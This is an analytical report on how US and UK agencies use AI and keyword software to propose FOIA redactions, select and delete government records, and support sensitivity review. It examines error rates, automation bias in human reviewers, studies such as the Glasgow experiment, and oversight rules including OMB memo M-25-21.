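The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published more about its tool than any other agency described here. In September, the Post reported that HHS was developing a system called FRED with an unnamed contractor, according to *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). On 24 November, HHS launched a website that lets people search tens of thousands of government records in one place, and described a FOIA pilot in a fact sheet (HHS, 2026). The fact sheet doesn't use the name FRED, but the pilot is probably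 the same project.

The pilot covers almost the entire process. The software searches agency records, removes duplicates, helps judge relevance and proposes redactions. It also gives a reason for each decision and refers to agency guidance, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews* explains.

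In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. Another test covered 44,811 pages in about 19 hours. HHS estimates that the technology could save months of work and says human analysts review and approve every suggestion.

Those hours don't include human review. If an analyst spent ten seconds considering each of the 148,813 redactions, the review would take about 413 hours. Reading all 13,089 pages at two minutes each would take 436 hours. The software may still save a lot of time, because many redactions repeat the same name and an analyst could approve them together.

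HHS reports an "error rate" below 5% without defining it. Applied to the 13,089-page test, that limit could allow very different numbers of mistakes:

| If the rate is the share of | A 5% rate would mean |
|---|---|
| Redactions that are wrong | 7,441 redactions |
| Pages with at least one error | 654 pages |
| Documents with at least one error | 55 documents |

HHS's other result is that the software left no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers visible on the pages that staff checked by hand. This is encouraging, but HHS hasn't said how many pages staff checked. If they had checked 400 pages chosen at random and found no misses, up to 98 of the 13,089 pages could still contain misses, at 95% confidence.

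HHS has not published a separate count of false redactions. Software that blacked out every word would also leave no names visible, so the absence of visible names doesn't show whether the 148,813 redactions were justified. They might all be, since a long table of patients could easily need dozens on each page. A second reviewer could check by sampling the redactions and judging whether the text underneath needed to be hidden, and HHS may already have done this to get its 5% figure.

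The software's speed also varies greatly with the material. It reviewed one spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in two and a half minutes, but took "a few days" to review another with 231,457. If that means three days, it was more than 100 times slower per cell. Some cells held a single piece of data and others more than 1,100 words.

The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the CDC within HHS, had earlier tested AI for finding confidential personal data and dropped it. A spokesperson said in August 2023 that the software had not met the office's needs "in an efficient and timely manner", according to Information Today's *The Impact of AI on Public Records Requests* (2024). Language models have improved greatly since then, so the test is weak evidence about the new pilot.

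### Interior, Justice and State

The Interior Department uses Microsoft tools for FOIA work, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone, an AI company. Yildirim reports that staff still review the tools' recommendations. Keough's unconfirmed story about failures in the Epstein review names Veritone, but neither that story nor the Post's findings include an error rate. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, lists its redaction tools as low-impact, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

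The State Department tried AI on three tasks in 2022–24. Besides its classifier for cables, it tried a pop-up assistant on its FOIA website that directed people to records already online or to pending requests like theirs. People could ask to be notified when the department released the records. If the assistant worked well, some people would get their answer without making a request. They could still make one if it misunderstood them, so they would lose only a little time.

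The remaining pilot grouped requests about the same event and turned them into a single search. FOIA staff approved each request before software converted it into a query. Grouping requests could avoid much duplicated work, but a poorly written query would affect everyone in the group. The department also tried to identify classified or sensitive material among the search results. Eric Stein said of this effort, "We're not sure we're going to succeed, but we're going to try." The department planned to share the pilot's results in early 2024, but no error rates seem to have become public.

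The idea of software that proposes redactions predates these purchases. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, built a prototype called FOIA Assistant that suggested redactions under at least three of the nine exemptions. MITRE's *Some U.S. Government Agencies Are Testing out AI* quotes Brad Brown of MITRE as saying "humans are still going to have to make the decisions".

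OGIS's *Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance* (2025) provides the best survey of how common such tools are. In early 2025, 50 of 269 federal respondents (18.6%) reported using AI or machine learning for FOIA. OGIS describes this as use in "FOIA processing", but the question covered only organising, finding and retrieving records, so the survey can't show how many agencies used AI to redact them.

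The figure may also be too low even for searches. In the same survey, 74% of respondents used e-discovery software, such as RelativityOne. Some of these products have machine learning built in, and an agency might not think of its search software as AI. MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA* describes how volunteers read more than a hundred agency reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that many agencies already used such built-in functions or planned to use AI.

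OGIS encouraged agencies to explore using AI to respond to requests faster, but warned that the technology is "not a substitute" for the judgement of FOIA professionals about exemptions and foreseeable harm.

### Would AI redact too much?

Critics expect the tools to worsen over-redaction. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told FedScoop that agencies tend to redact too much and that AI trained on their past responses will do the same. Kunkler said automating redactions "almost guarantees" that DHS will over-redact. David Cullier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

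Agencies probably over-redact, since they often release more on appeal. Exemption 5 has an especially bad reputation. Requesters call it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption, according to Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*. Harper's examples of its use include a decades-old CIA history of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba.

Whether a tool copies this habit depends on how the agency builds it. RelativityOne learns from reviewers' decisions, so it could easily learn their mistakes. A language model that follows written instructions doesn't need to be trained on an agency's old redactions. The agency could instruct it to apply the exemptions narrowly and to explain what harm each release would cause. Kunkler's "almost guarantees" is too strong as a claim about all tools. But the habit could return if staff adjusted the instructions until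 the model matched past redactions, or if they reported agreement with those redactions as accuracy.

Agencies also have an incentive to redact too much, because releasing a Social Security number can lead to news coverage and lawsuits, while an unnecessary redaction usually has no consequences. An agency that worries mainly about releasing private information will want a tool that misses very little, even if it flags too much. In Larooij and Graus's experiment, nearly half of the sentences flagged by the prompt that found more of the deliberative sentences were not deliberative. Current models can probably do much better, but no agency seems to have published a comparable test of one.

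Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union accepts that AI could help find documents, but argues that redaction is a legal question for which AI is "simply not ready". This is a broad claim about tools that few outsiders have tested, but the agencies are also asking the public to trust these tools without much evidence.

The agencies' best argument is that delay also keeps information from the public. According to Marshall, simple requests took an average of 49 days across the government and 171 days at the Department of Education. A journalist who needs a record before an election gains little from a perfectly redacted copy that arrives a year later. DHS alone ended the 2025 fiscal year with 245,572 requests pending, even though it had processed nearly a million.

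People also make many of the mistakes that critics fear from AI. The Epstein reviewers, for example, blacked out different words in each of six copies of the same presentation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* argues that AI with proper guardrails could become the safest option as well as the fastest and cheapest. AI might also reduce over-redaction. The University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* predicts that tools will help staff separate exempt material from the rest of a document. A reviewer in a hurry may black out an entire paragraph to hide one sentence, while software could black out only that sentence just as quickly.

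Agencies also promise that people will check the results, but they have fewer people to do it. FedScoop reports that more than 600 government information specialists, the job category for FOIA staff, have left since the start of Trump's second term, including nearly 100 from DHS. Yildirim also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. An officer with a large backlog has a strong incentive to accept plausible suggestions.

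A fairly simple test would give both sides evidence they now lack. An agency could collect records whose redactions it had removed after an appeal or lawsuit, give the tool the unredacted versions, and count how many of the overturned redactions the tool proposed. The agency would also need to include redactions that had survived a challenge, since otherwise a tool that never redacted anything would get a perfect score. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

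Marshall wants agencies to measure whether AI leads to faster and fuller disclosure. The legal scholar Ronald Capaldi calls for audits of the AI tools and for agencies to explain publicly how they use them, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*. In 2024, a subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee, on which Marshall served, called on the Justice Department to issue guidance on AI. The department had not done so by September 2026.

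### Why requesters rarely notice a false redaction

A redaction hides the text a requester would need to challenge it. Suppose a released memo reads "Officers should question travellers who", followed by a black box marked with exemption 7(E). The requester can see the exemption and the length of the box, but can't tell whether it covers a secret sign of smuggling or a phrase from a public training manual.

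People outside an agency can sometimes spot a mistaken redaction. The agency may release two copies of a document with different redactions, or the hidden words may already be public elsewhere. The surrounding text can also reveal them, as it did when the Justice Department blacked out Joseph in a nativity scene. Such clues tend to expose absurd errors. They would not help anyone find a sentence wrongly hidden in a memo that nobody outside the agency has seen.

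Requesters usually don't know whether AI proposed a redaction. Marshall argued in 2023 that agencies should tell them whenever AI is involved. If several people learned that the same tool had handled the records they requested, they could compare results and look for a repeated mistake, such as a public official's name blacked out in every file.

Asking the agency for the tool's test results may not help. FedScoop obtained two of CBP's "model cards", which describe how an AI model works and how well it performs, but the agency had blacked out almost everything. FedScoop reports that the redactions included the performance section of the card for a model that checks passports. CBP said that the details could help people evade law enforcement. This is a plausible reason to hide how software spots a false passport, but a weaker reason to hide how often a FOIA tool blacks out the wrong sentence.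 Capaldi is concerned that an agency might also use the exemption for trade secrets to withhold details of a contractor's software.

### What appeals and judges can correct

An appeal is the cheapest way to have a withholding decision reviewed, and it can get more material released. CBP had withheld in full three documents about examining phones and other devices. In 2012, after an appeal, it released redacted versions and conceded that its FOIA staff might have withheld too much.

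Few people appeal when an agency withholds information they requested. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies withheld information from about 669,000 requesters and received 32,059 appeals, or fewer than five for every 100 of those requesters. Some appeals were about other problems, such as a poor search. Agencies took 94 days on average to decide an appeal, and the number of overdue appeals more than doubled to 11,652.

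A low appeal rate can leave many AI errors in place. If CBP's tool were to handle 120,000 requests with ten redactions each, and 1% of the redactions were still wrong after an officer's review, there would be 12,000 wrong redactions. If requesters appealed 5% of them, CBP would re-examine 600 and leave the other 11,400 in place. An agency could correct more of them by searching its earlier releases for the same mistake after each successful appeal.

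Mediation is free but can't force an agency to release anything. OGIS handled 6,061 cases in fiscal year 2025 and closed 99% of its cases within 90 days (OGIS, 2026).

When a requester sues, the agency usually has to produce an itemised list of what it withheld, known as a Vaughn index, with a reason for each item. These reasons can be very general, because a detailed one might reveal the withheld information. In litigation over its monitoring of social media, CBP described some redactions as covering the "scope and investigatory focus" of its work (*Exhibit A*, 2021). It would be hard to judge from that phrase whether CBP had redacted too much. CBP later gave the court more detail about specific redactions in the *Supplemental Declaration of Patrick Howard* (2021). Requesters who don't sue rarely get that much explanation.

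The list may not explain why a tool suggested a redaction, since officials can write the justification afterwards. If HHS keeps the reason its software records for each redaction, along with the analyst's decision to accept or change it, an appeals officer could see whether anyone had thought about the disputed passage. A record showing that an analyst approved 500 redactions in a minute would be evidence that the analyst had not considered each one.

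Courts can also examine whether an agency searched properly, which is the main way to challenge the wrongful tagging of a document as irrelevant. In *Am. Immigr. Council v. U.S. Customs & Border Patrol* (2022), as summarised by the Department of Justice, the plaintiffs objected that CBP's search had found one document in one category and none in another, even though CBP officers had taken part in the programme the request covered. The plaintiffs had grounds for suspicion because they already knew about the programme. A requester who receives 450 of 500 relevant documents probably won't notice that 50 are missing.

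A judge can also read the unredacted records in private (*in camera* review) and compare the hidden words with the agency's reason for hiding them. Judges do this sparingly, mostly when the documents are few and short, and in 2023 one refused to do it in a case against CBP. A judge is unlikely to read 148,813 redactions but could inspect a random sample.

Even a successful lawsuit can take too long to be useful. Immigration lawyers asked CBP for records on how it inspects people entering the country, and CBP released nearly 400 documents. Seven years after the request, the two sides were still arguing over Exemption 7(E) redactions in a few dozen of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Immigration Lawyers Association v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2020).

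## British trials and experiments on human reviewers

British departments use software at an earlier stage than redaction, to help decide which digital files to destroy. An appeal cannot restore a destroyed file, whereas a judge can order an agency to uncover a wrongly redacted sentence because the agency still has the original. British researchers have also run one of the few controlled experiments on people reviewing government records with a classifier's help. It tests the common official promise that a person will catch the software's mistakes.

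### What departments have to decide

Under the Public Records Act 1958, government departments must pick out records of historical value, a step called *selection*, and transfer them to the UK's National Archives or another approved archive within 20 years. In *sensitivity review*, which follows selection, departments check the selected records for anything exempt from release, such as personal details or remarks that could damage relations with another country.

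| Decision | Possible mistake | Can the department correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the file | The file had historical value | No, once the last copy has gone |
| Keep it in the department | The file was worthless, or belonged in the archive | Yes |
| Transfer it closed to the public | The file was harmless | Yes, by opening it later |
| Transfer it open to the public | The file contained a secret | Only partly, because readers may have copied it |

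Departments used to transfer between 2% and 5% of their paper records, but they now hold far more digital records. *Alexa, is this a historical record?*, by Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues, cites an informal government estimate from 2017 of 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents, many of them on badly organised shared drives. Keeping everything would be expensive and would conflict with data protection law, since many files contain personal information that departments no longer need.

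### The Cabinet Office's deletion tool

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, had this problem when it retired an IT system called Apollo. The system held 11 million files in 170 formats, according to Trendall (2023), in *Cabinet Office taps data analytics firm for 'spring clean'*. The Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review*, an official description of its tool from February 2024, estimates that one person can review up to 200,000 documents a year. At that rate, one person would take 55 years to review the Apollo files and would spend about 32 seconds on each, close to the pace that the Justice Department set for its Epstein reviewers.

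The tool is a weighted keyword filter. Staff compiled a "lexicon" of words and phrases that suggest a file has historical value, and others that suggest it is "ROT" (redundant, outdated or trivial). They considered machine learning but had too few labelled files to train a classifier.

Search software gives each file a score based on the listed terms it contains. A term counts more if it appears often in the file, if few other files contain it, and if the file is short. The word "template" would therefore count more in a ten-word email than in a 5,000-word report. Staff read samples of files with different scores and choose the threshold for deletion.

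The file's format also affects the result. In some formats, such as PDFs and scanned images, at least about 15% of files have historical value, and the software generally proposes deleting one only if it finds a ROT term and no value terms. In other formats, such as database files, fewer than 1% are valuable, and the software proposes deleting a file if it finds no value terms. It always keeps the archive files in which Microsoft Outlook stores whole mailboxes.

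If the software can't read a file's text, it can use only the file's name and folder. The Cabinet Office gives the example of an unreadable PDF called "RE inv: August workshop", which the tool would propose for deletion. That is probably the right choice, but the formats that the tool deletes by default include "wp", a file extension used by the old word processor WordPerfect. If an adviser saved a frank memo about a minister's resignation as "jbdraft2.wp", it would go on the deletion list unless the folder's name contained a value term.

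Archivists remove obvious rubbish before running the tool, adjust the lexicon for each collection, test it on a sample, and review the list of proposed deletions. The departmental records officer must then approve the deletions by email. Staff save the list and the code so they can explain later why they deleted a file, but they can't restore it. The Cabinet Office accepts that this makes an appeal impossible.

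The department approved the lexicon on 30 June 2022 and permanently deleted 1,663,180 files on 22 July. Reading them all at two minutes each would have taken one person about 31 years, so whoever gave permission was approving a method and its test results. The Cabinet Office calls deletion "a human decision", which is true in the sense that a person approved the method, much as with the State Department cables that nobody read before release.

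By early 2024 the tool had reviewed 5.1 million files. UKRI, a public research funder, more recently described a related project in *AI for accountability*, which gave a capacity of 11 million records per cycle and £2.2 million in avoided costs, and reported that other major departments had adopted the system. UKRI calls the work sensitivity review, but the Cabinet Office's document rules out that use, so the figures probably refer to sorting files for deletion. The deletions are still small compared with the department's total holdings, which UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal* put at 305 million digital objects in 2018–19, 634 million in 2021–22 and 630 million the following year.

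### What an error rate of 0.6% could mean

The Cabinet Office requires that the tool wrongly mark fewer than 1% of files for deletion. The department reports that the pilot's error rate was probably below 0.6%, compared with about 1% for people. If 0.6% of the files deleted in July 2022 had historical value, it destroyed about 10,000 valuable files. But the percentage may refer to all 5.1 million files reviewed, not just those marked for deletion, in which case the number could be about 30,000.

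The 1% limit is also easy to meet in formats where fewer than 1% of files are valuable, because the department could delete every file unopened and stay within it. As with the State Department's classifier, a tool can score well mainly because the items it needs to find are rare.

The share of valuable files that were kept would be a better measure, but the department has not published it. If 2% of the 5.1 million files were valuable, there were 102,000 of them, and losing 10,000 would mean losing almost one in ten.

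The test may also have been too small to show that the tool is better than people. The Cabinet Office's rule of thumb is to sample 10% of a collection or, if that is too many, 1,000 files. Six errors in 1,000 files would be a rate of 0.6%, but the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 1.3%, a range that includes both the department's limit and its 1% estimate for human reviewers. The Cabinet Office admits that manual reviewers often kept no record of why they destroyed a file, which left their error rate unknown. The 1% presumably comes from a separate test, but the department has not described one.

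In the department's defence, it could not realistically have read the files carefully. Without the tool, it would probably have left them unsorted for years, so historians could not have used them and old personal data would have stayed on file. The department also published its method and admitted that it would lose some valuable files, while most of the American agencies disclosed less.

The approach is now part of official advice. *AI Insights*, government guidance on managing old digital files updated in November 2025, suggests as an example that fewer than 1% of the files marked as worthless should turn out to have historical value. A department might tolerate a rate of 5% for worthless files that the software fails to mark, because keeping them does less harm. The guidance recommends the same sample sizes as the Cabinet Office, and an audit trail with the title of each deleted item,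 the date and the reason, from which a historian could at least learn that a file had existed.

### The National Archives' trial of commercial AI

The National Archives had tried software built for lawsuits some years earlier. Its paper, *The application of technology-assisted review*, concluded that such tools could support both selection and sensitivity review. Around 2020, the National Archives tested whether machine learning could do the selection.

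The National Archives' *Using AI for digital selection in government* describes a trial of five suppliers' products: Adlib Elevate, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Iron Mountain's InSight and RecordPoint's Records365. Each supplier had the same budget and up to eight weeks. They received 118,677 of the archive's own files, each labelled with how long staff should keep it. The archive asked them to use only the content of each file, because folder names would have made the task too easy. Its data scientists also built a simple model for comparison.

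Kuppili Venkata and colleagues report the results without saying which supplier got which score. The three best systems all had precision above 90%, but only one had recall above 90%. To the team's surprise, their own model did better than every commercial product. They tried two standard methods on a test set of 18,767 documents, 4,296 of which belonged in the permanent archive:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall | Valuable documents missed |
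|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84% | 98% | 30% | about 3,010 |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 93% | 90% | about 430 |

The first method was 84% accurate, but it would have discarded seven in ten of the documents worth keeping. A rule that discarded every document would have been 77% accurate.

The comparison with the suppliers was not entirely fair. The in-house model was trained on 96% of the available data, while one product, which required staff to label documents through its own interface, used only 6%. That product's result may be the more realistic one, because a department with a disorganised shared drive won't have 100,000 labelled files unless it has already done most of the review work.

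The labels were also imperfect because each file had inherited its folder's label, so a note about lunch in an important folder counted as worth preserving. In the test set, 23% of documents belonged in the archive, far more than the 2% to 5% typical of paper records. The better in-house model wrongly selected about 2% of worthless documents. If its error rates stayed the same on a collection in which 2% of files were valuable, its precision would fall from 93% to about 48%.

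Kuppili Venkata and colleagues could not say whether 90% recall was good enough, because they had no figures for how well people do the same job. None of the products showed why it had selected or rejected a particular file. The National Archives concluded that commercial tools could help with selection but could not replace the expertise of records managers.

AI has improved a great deal since then, but no comparable British trial of current language models seems to have been published. In a written answer to Parliament, *National Archives* (Bryant, 2025), the minister said that officials were still "investigating" AI tools for selection and sensitivity review. The National Archives' *Digital ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (August 2025) offered departments a way to score their own readiness for both tasks. *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study by researchers at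 Loughborough and Oxford, reports John Sheridan of The National Archives' view that the best process will resemble a series of sieves. Simple tools would remove the obvious material, more advanced models would sort what remained, and experts would read the most important files.

Some departments already use AI in sensitivity review. Software from FCDO Services, part of the Foreign Office, highlights passages that may be exempt under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, using rules FCDO Services wrote for each exemption. FCDO Services adapted the system for the Treasury, whose old files come in more than 247 types. The software helps reviewers redact every version of a document in the same way, which might have prevented the six different versions of one presentation in the Epstein files. According to FCDO Services' *Sensitivity reviewing for His Majesty's (HM) Treasury*, the AI guides reviewers,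 who make the decisions. FCDO Services gives no error rate for the software or the reviewers.

### Eight reviewers in Glasgow

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested how such guidance affects reviewers in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), using real government documents at the University of Glasgow. Their eight participants had a background in politics or international relations and knew freedom of information law, but were not professional reviewers. They received an hour of training and practised on eight documents.

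Each participant then reviewed three batches of 20 documents, looking for personal information and anything that might harm international relations. Expert reviewers from government departments had judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive and the other 15 not sensitive. One batch came without classifier predictions. In another, a simulated classifier flagged three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15. In the third, all the classifier's predictions matched the experts' decisions. The participants knew that the classifier could be wrong, but not how often.

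These are the combined results for all eight people:

| Result | No predictions | Classifier with errors | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found, out of 40 | 13 | 23 | 34 |
| Ordinary documents cleared, out of 120 | 82 | 96 | 93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Words read per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the first two rows, each converted to a share. Guessing at random would score about 0.50, so participants without help did no better than chance. With the imperfect classifier, they were more accurate and 72% faster.

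McDonald and colleagues don't report separate results for the documents that the classifier got wrong, but a minimum can be worked out from the individual scores. The classifier made five mistakes in the batch, so the eight people had 40 chances to catch one. Two people found four of the five sensitive documents, while the classifier had flagged only three, so each caught at least one that it had missed. Three others cleared more ordinary documents than the classifier had, and between them must have overruled at least five wrong flags. The eight people therefore caught at least seven of the 40 mistakes, and possibly many more.

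But they also overruled the classifier when it was right. On its own, the classifier would have found 24 of the 40 sensitive documents and cleared 96 of the 120 ordinary ones. The people using it found 23 and cleared 96. They corrected some of its mistakes but added about as many of their own, so their review did not improve accuracy.

When the classifier was perfect, every disagreement with it counted as a mistake by the participant. Participants still missed six of the 40 sensitive documents and wrongly marked 27 of the 120 ordinary ones as sensitive. Some of these disagreements may have been reasonable, since only one expert had judged each document. In earlier work by the same group, experts agreed with one another only moderately.

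Agreeing with the classifier also saved time. Participants read an average of 288 words per minute when they cleared a document that the classifier had also cleared, but only 188 when they cleared one it had flagged, presumably because they were looking for something they might have missed. The difference is nearly a minute for a 500-word document, which would give a reviewer with a daily quota good reason to agree with the classifier.

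The experiment was so small that finding one more sensitive document raised a person's score by 20 percentage points. Each condition also used a different set of documents, so the batch without predictions may have been harder. McDonald and colleagues note that experts might respond differently. They suggest that governments could hire less experienced reviewers, give them a classifier, and save the experts for the riskiest files. The speed results support this, but participants using the imperfect classifier missed 17 of the 40 sensitive documents, far too many for a department about to release files to the public.

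### Comparing people with software in legal review

Lawyers have studied the question for longer, because each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. The classic study, Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), used results from a public evaluation in which teams searched emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. On five topics, teams using software found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. People who read the documents one by one found 59% of the relevant documents, and 32% of those they selected were relevant. The teams using software needed to read only about 2% of the collection.

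The study did much to persuade lawyers that reading everything was not the safest method. But it had some weaknesses as a contest. Cormack belonged to the team that produced four of the five software results. A senior lawyer settled disputed judgements only when a team appealed, so some errors probably remained in the answer key.

The result also doesn't apply directly to government records. McDonald and colleagues note that in a lawsuit people usually read only the documents that software ranks as likely to be relevant. When they wrote, official practice in Britain was for someone to read every document before release. Under that practice, software can speed up the reading but can't remove the need for 98% of it.

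Language models have since done well on related legal work. *Better Call GPT* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared them with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers at finding legal issues in contracts, using senior lawyers' judgements as the answer key. The best models were at least as accurate as the people and took seconds instead of hours. The researchers worked for a company that sells legal software, but current models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

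Contracts are probably easier to review than government files. A contract contains most of what a reviewer needs to know, while a diplomatic memo may not show whether its subject is still alive or whether its contents are already public. Larooij and Graus's test on White House papers was closer to sensitivity review, and the small model they used missed a fifth of the deliberative sentences even with its best prompt.

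### Automation bias

Automation bias affects people even when they have the information to see that a machine's suggestion is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it. Those with the aid had apparently stopped checking the instruments because they expected the computer to warn them.

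Reviewers who look mainly at highlighted passages are in a similar position. They may assume the software has already checked an unmarked name, whereas without highlighting they would have to search the whole page for names. Missing a name is especially dangerous in redaction because nothing on the page draws attention to the mistake.

Expertise helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some wrong.

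| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so an agency that checked only those cases would see no benefit from employing experts. Experience helped a lot when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The exact percentages may not apply to records, because reading a scan is very different from reading a memo.

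The Glasgow participants overruled even a perfect classifier about a fifth of the time, so they were not simply obeying it, but they had trouble knowing when to disagree. The classifier displayed a confidence score for each prediction, and participants tended to agree more often when the score was high. The researchers had assigned the scores more or less at random, so a high score was no evidence that a prediction was correct. With only eight participants, the differences in agreement between individual confidence levels were not statistically significant.

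A larger review suggests that the Glasgow result was not unusual. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. As models improve, more reviewers are likely to be worse at the task than the software they check. They could still be useful if the software's remaining errors are easy for a person to recognise, such as hiding Joseph's name in a nativity scene.

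### Do rules requiring human oversight work?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such findings undermine a common way of regulating government software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to recognise when the algorithm is wrong. Green concludes from the evidence that people generally can't do this reliably.

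Green also argues that a human-review rule that doesn't work can be worse than no rule. The promise of a human check makes a faulty tool seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need approval before going ahead. Customs and Border Protection, for example, would have to test whether officers notice bad recommendations from its redaction tool before the tool handles 100,000 requests. The British guidance is less strict: departments should give people "meaningful human control" and test the software against a benchmark, but the guidance does not include testing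 how well people oversee it.

Other scholars think human oversight can be made to work, or that it has uses besides correcting errors. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, self-control and the right motives. The Marine Corps employee who had to find 10,000 images in a few days probably lacked the time to judge them, and the Pentagon's threat of discipline gave staff a motive to remove too much. On this view, those failures are reasons to improve reviewers' working conditions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can also explain a decision, take responsibility for it or slow the process down. They want rules to specify which of these jobs the person should do.

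The State Department's experience also counts against the strongest version of Green's claim, since its expert reviewers overruled the classifier on many of the cables marked to be kept secret. But reviewers misread the guidance during the second check, so even experts with a manageable number of cables are not always reliable.

Evidence that people are poor overseers does not by itself justify going back to people working alone. The Glasgow participants performed worst without predictions, and the Epstein reviewers had little more than a highlighter to help them and exposed victims' names. Green's argument is most persuasive as a demand for evidence about the whole process, including the people in it.

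Agencies could collect that evidence during ordinary work by secretly adding documents with known mistakes to a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly use software to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A records office would have to remove the test documents before publishing anything, but it would learn how often its reviewers notice a missed name or an unnecessary redaction. None of the agencies described here seems to have published such a test.

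## The rules that apply to automated removal and review

Neither the United States nor Britain has adopted Green's proposal that agencies prove their human oversight works before they use an algorithm. American agencies instead follow a White House memo on AI, an older law on keeping records, and guidance from August 2026 on how that law applies to AI. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which a judge cited when ordering health pages restored, also applies to some web pages. The table shows whether each rule requires an agency to check before removing something, measure its errors, or give people a way to get the material back.

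| Rule | Check before removal | Measured error rate | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo M-25-21, for "high-impact" AI only | Tests of the tool and suitable human oversight | Tests, but no set measure or duty to publish the results | An appeal "when appropriate" |
| Federal Records Act | No | No | The agency must keep the record but need not republish it |
| National Archives' AI guidance | No | No | Only indirectly, by preserving evidence |
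| Paperwork Reduction Act | Public notice before an important page goes | No | Only through a court |

### Which tools the White House memo covers

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, is the main rule on how federal agencies use AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 3 April 2025, about five weeks after the Pentagon ordered its web purge. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo but kept much of the same structure, including a chief AI officer in each agency and a yearly public list of AI uses, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

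The memo's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as keyword filters. The memo would therefore not have covered the Pentagon's 59-word list or the word searches on the patient-safety website, even if it had been in force. It would cover a very simple classifier trained on a few hundred past decisions, because OMB does not exempt any learning system for being too simple.

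OMB also exempts national security systems, which generally include computers that handle classified information, so the State Department's cable classifier may well fall outside the memo. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the rules for high-impact AI, so those rules don't cover the team that Tulsi Gabbard credited with speeding up work on the assassination files. The Defense Department does have to follow them, but it doesn't have to list its individual AI uses publicly, so outsiders couldn't look up the tools if the Pentagon ran another purge with real AI tools.

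### Is removing a page or redacting a record "high-impact"?

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects certain interests. These include a person's civil rights or privacy, access to critical government services, health and safety, and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including "the blocking, removal, hiding, or limitation of the reach of protected speech".

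The presumption that using AI to remove protected speech is high-impact probably doesn't cover most of the pages that agencies took down. The First Amendment protects people's speech from the government, but it doesn't protect the government's own speech, such as a caption that the Army wrote for its photograph. The articles that outside doctors wrote for the patient-safety website are different, since a judge found that removing them was probably viewpoint discrimination. If a language model had picked those articles for removal, the agency would have had to presume that the use was high-impact. Using AI to remove a CDC page on contraception might also be high-impact because of the effect on health, but using it to remove a photograph of the *Enola Gay* probably wouldn't be.

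Redaction is not on OMB's list, but it fits the general definition better than unpublishing does. Leaving an abuse victim's name visible has a significant effect on the victim's privacy. OMB also recognises that AI can create a risk when it "silently declines to take an action", which describes a missed name well. False redactions are harder to fit under the definition, because a requester would have to argue that access to government records is a critical service or a civil right. The memo therefore gives more protection to people named in records than to people who ask for them.

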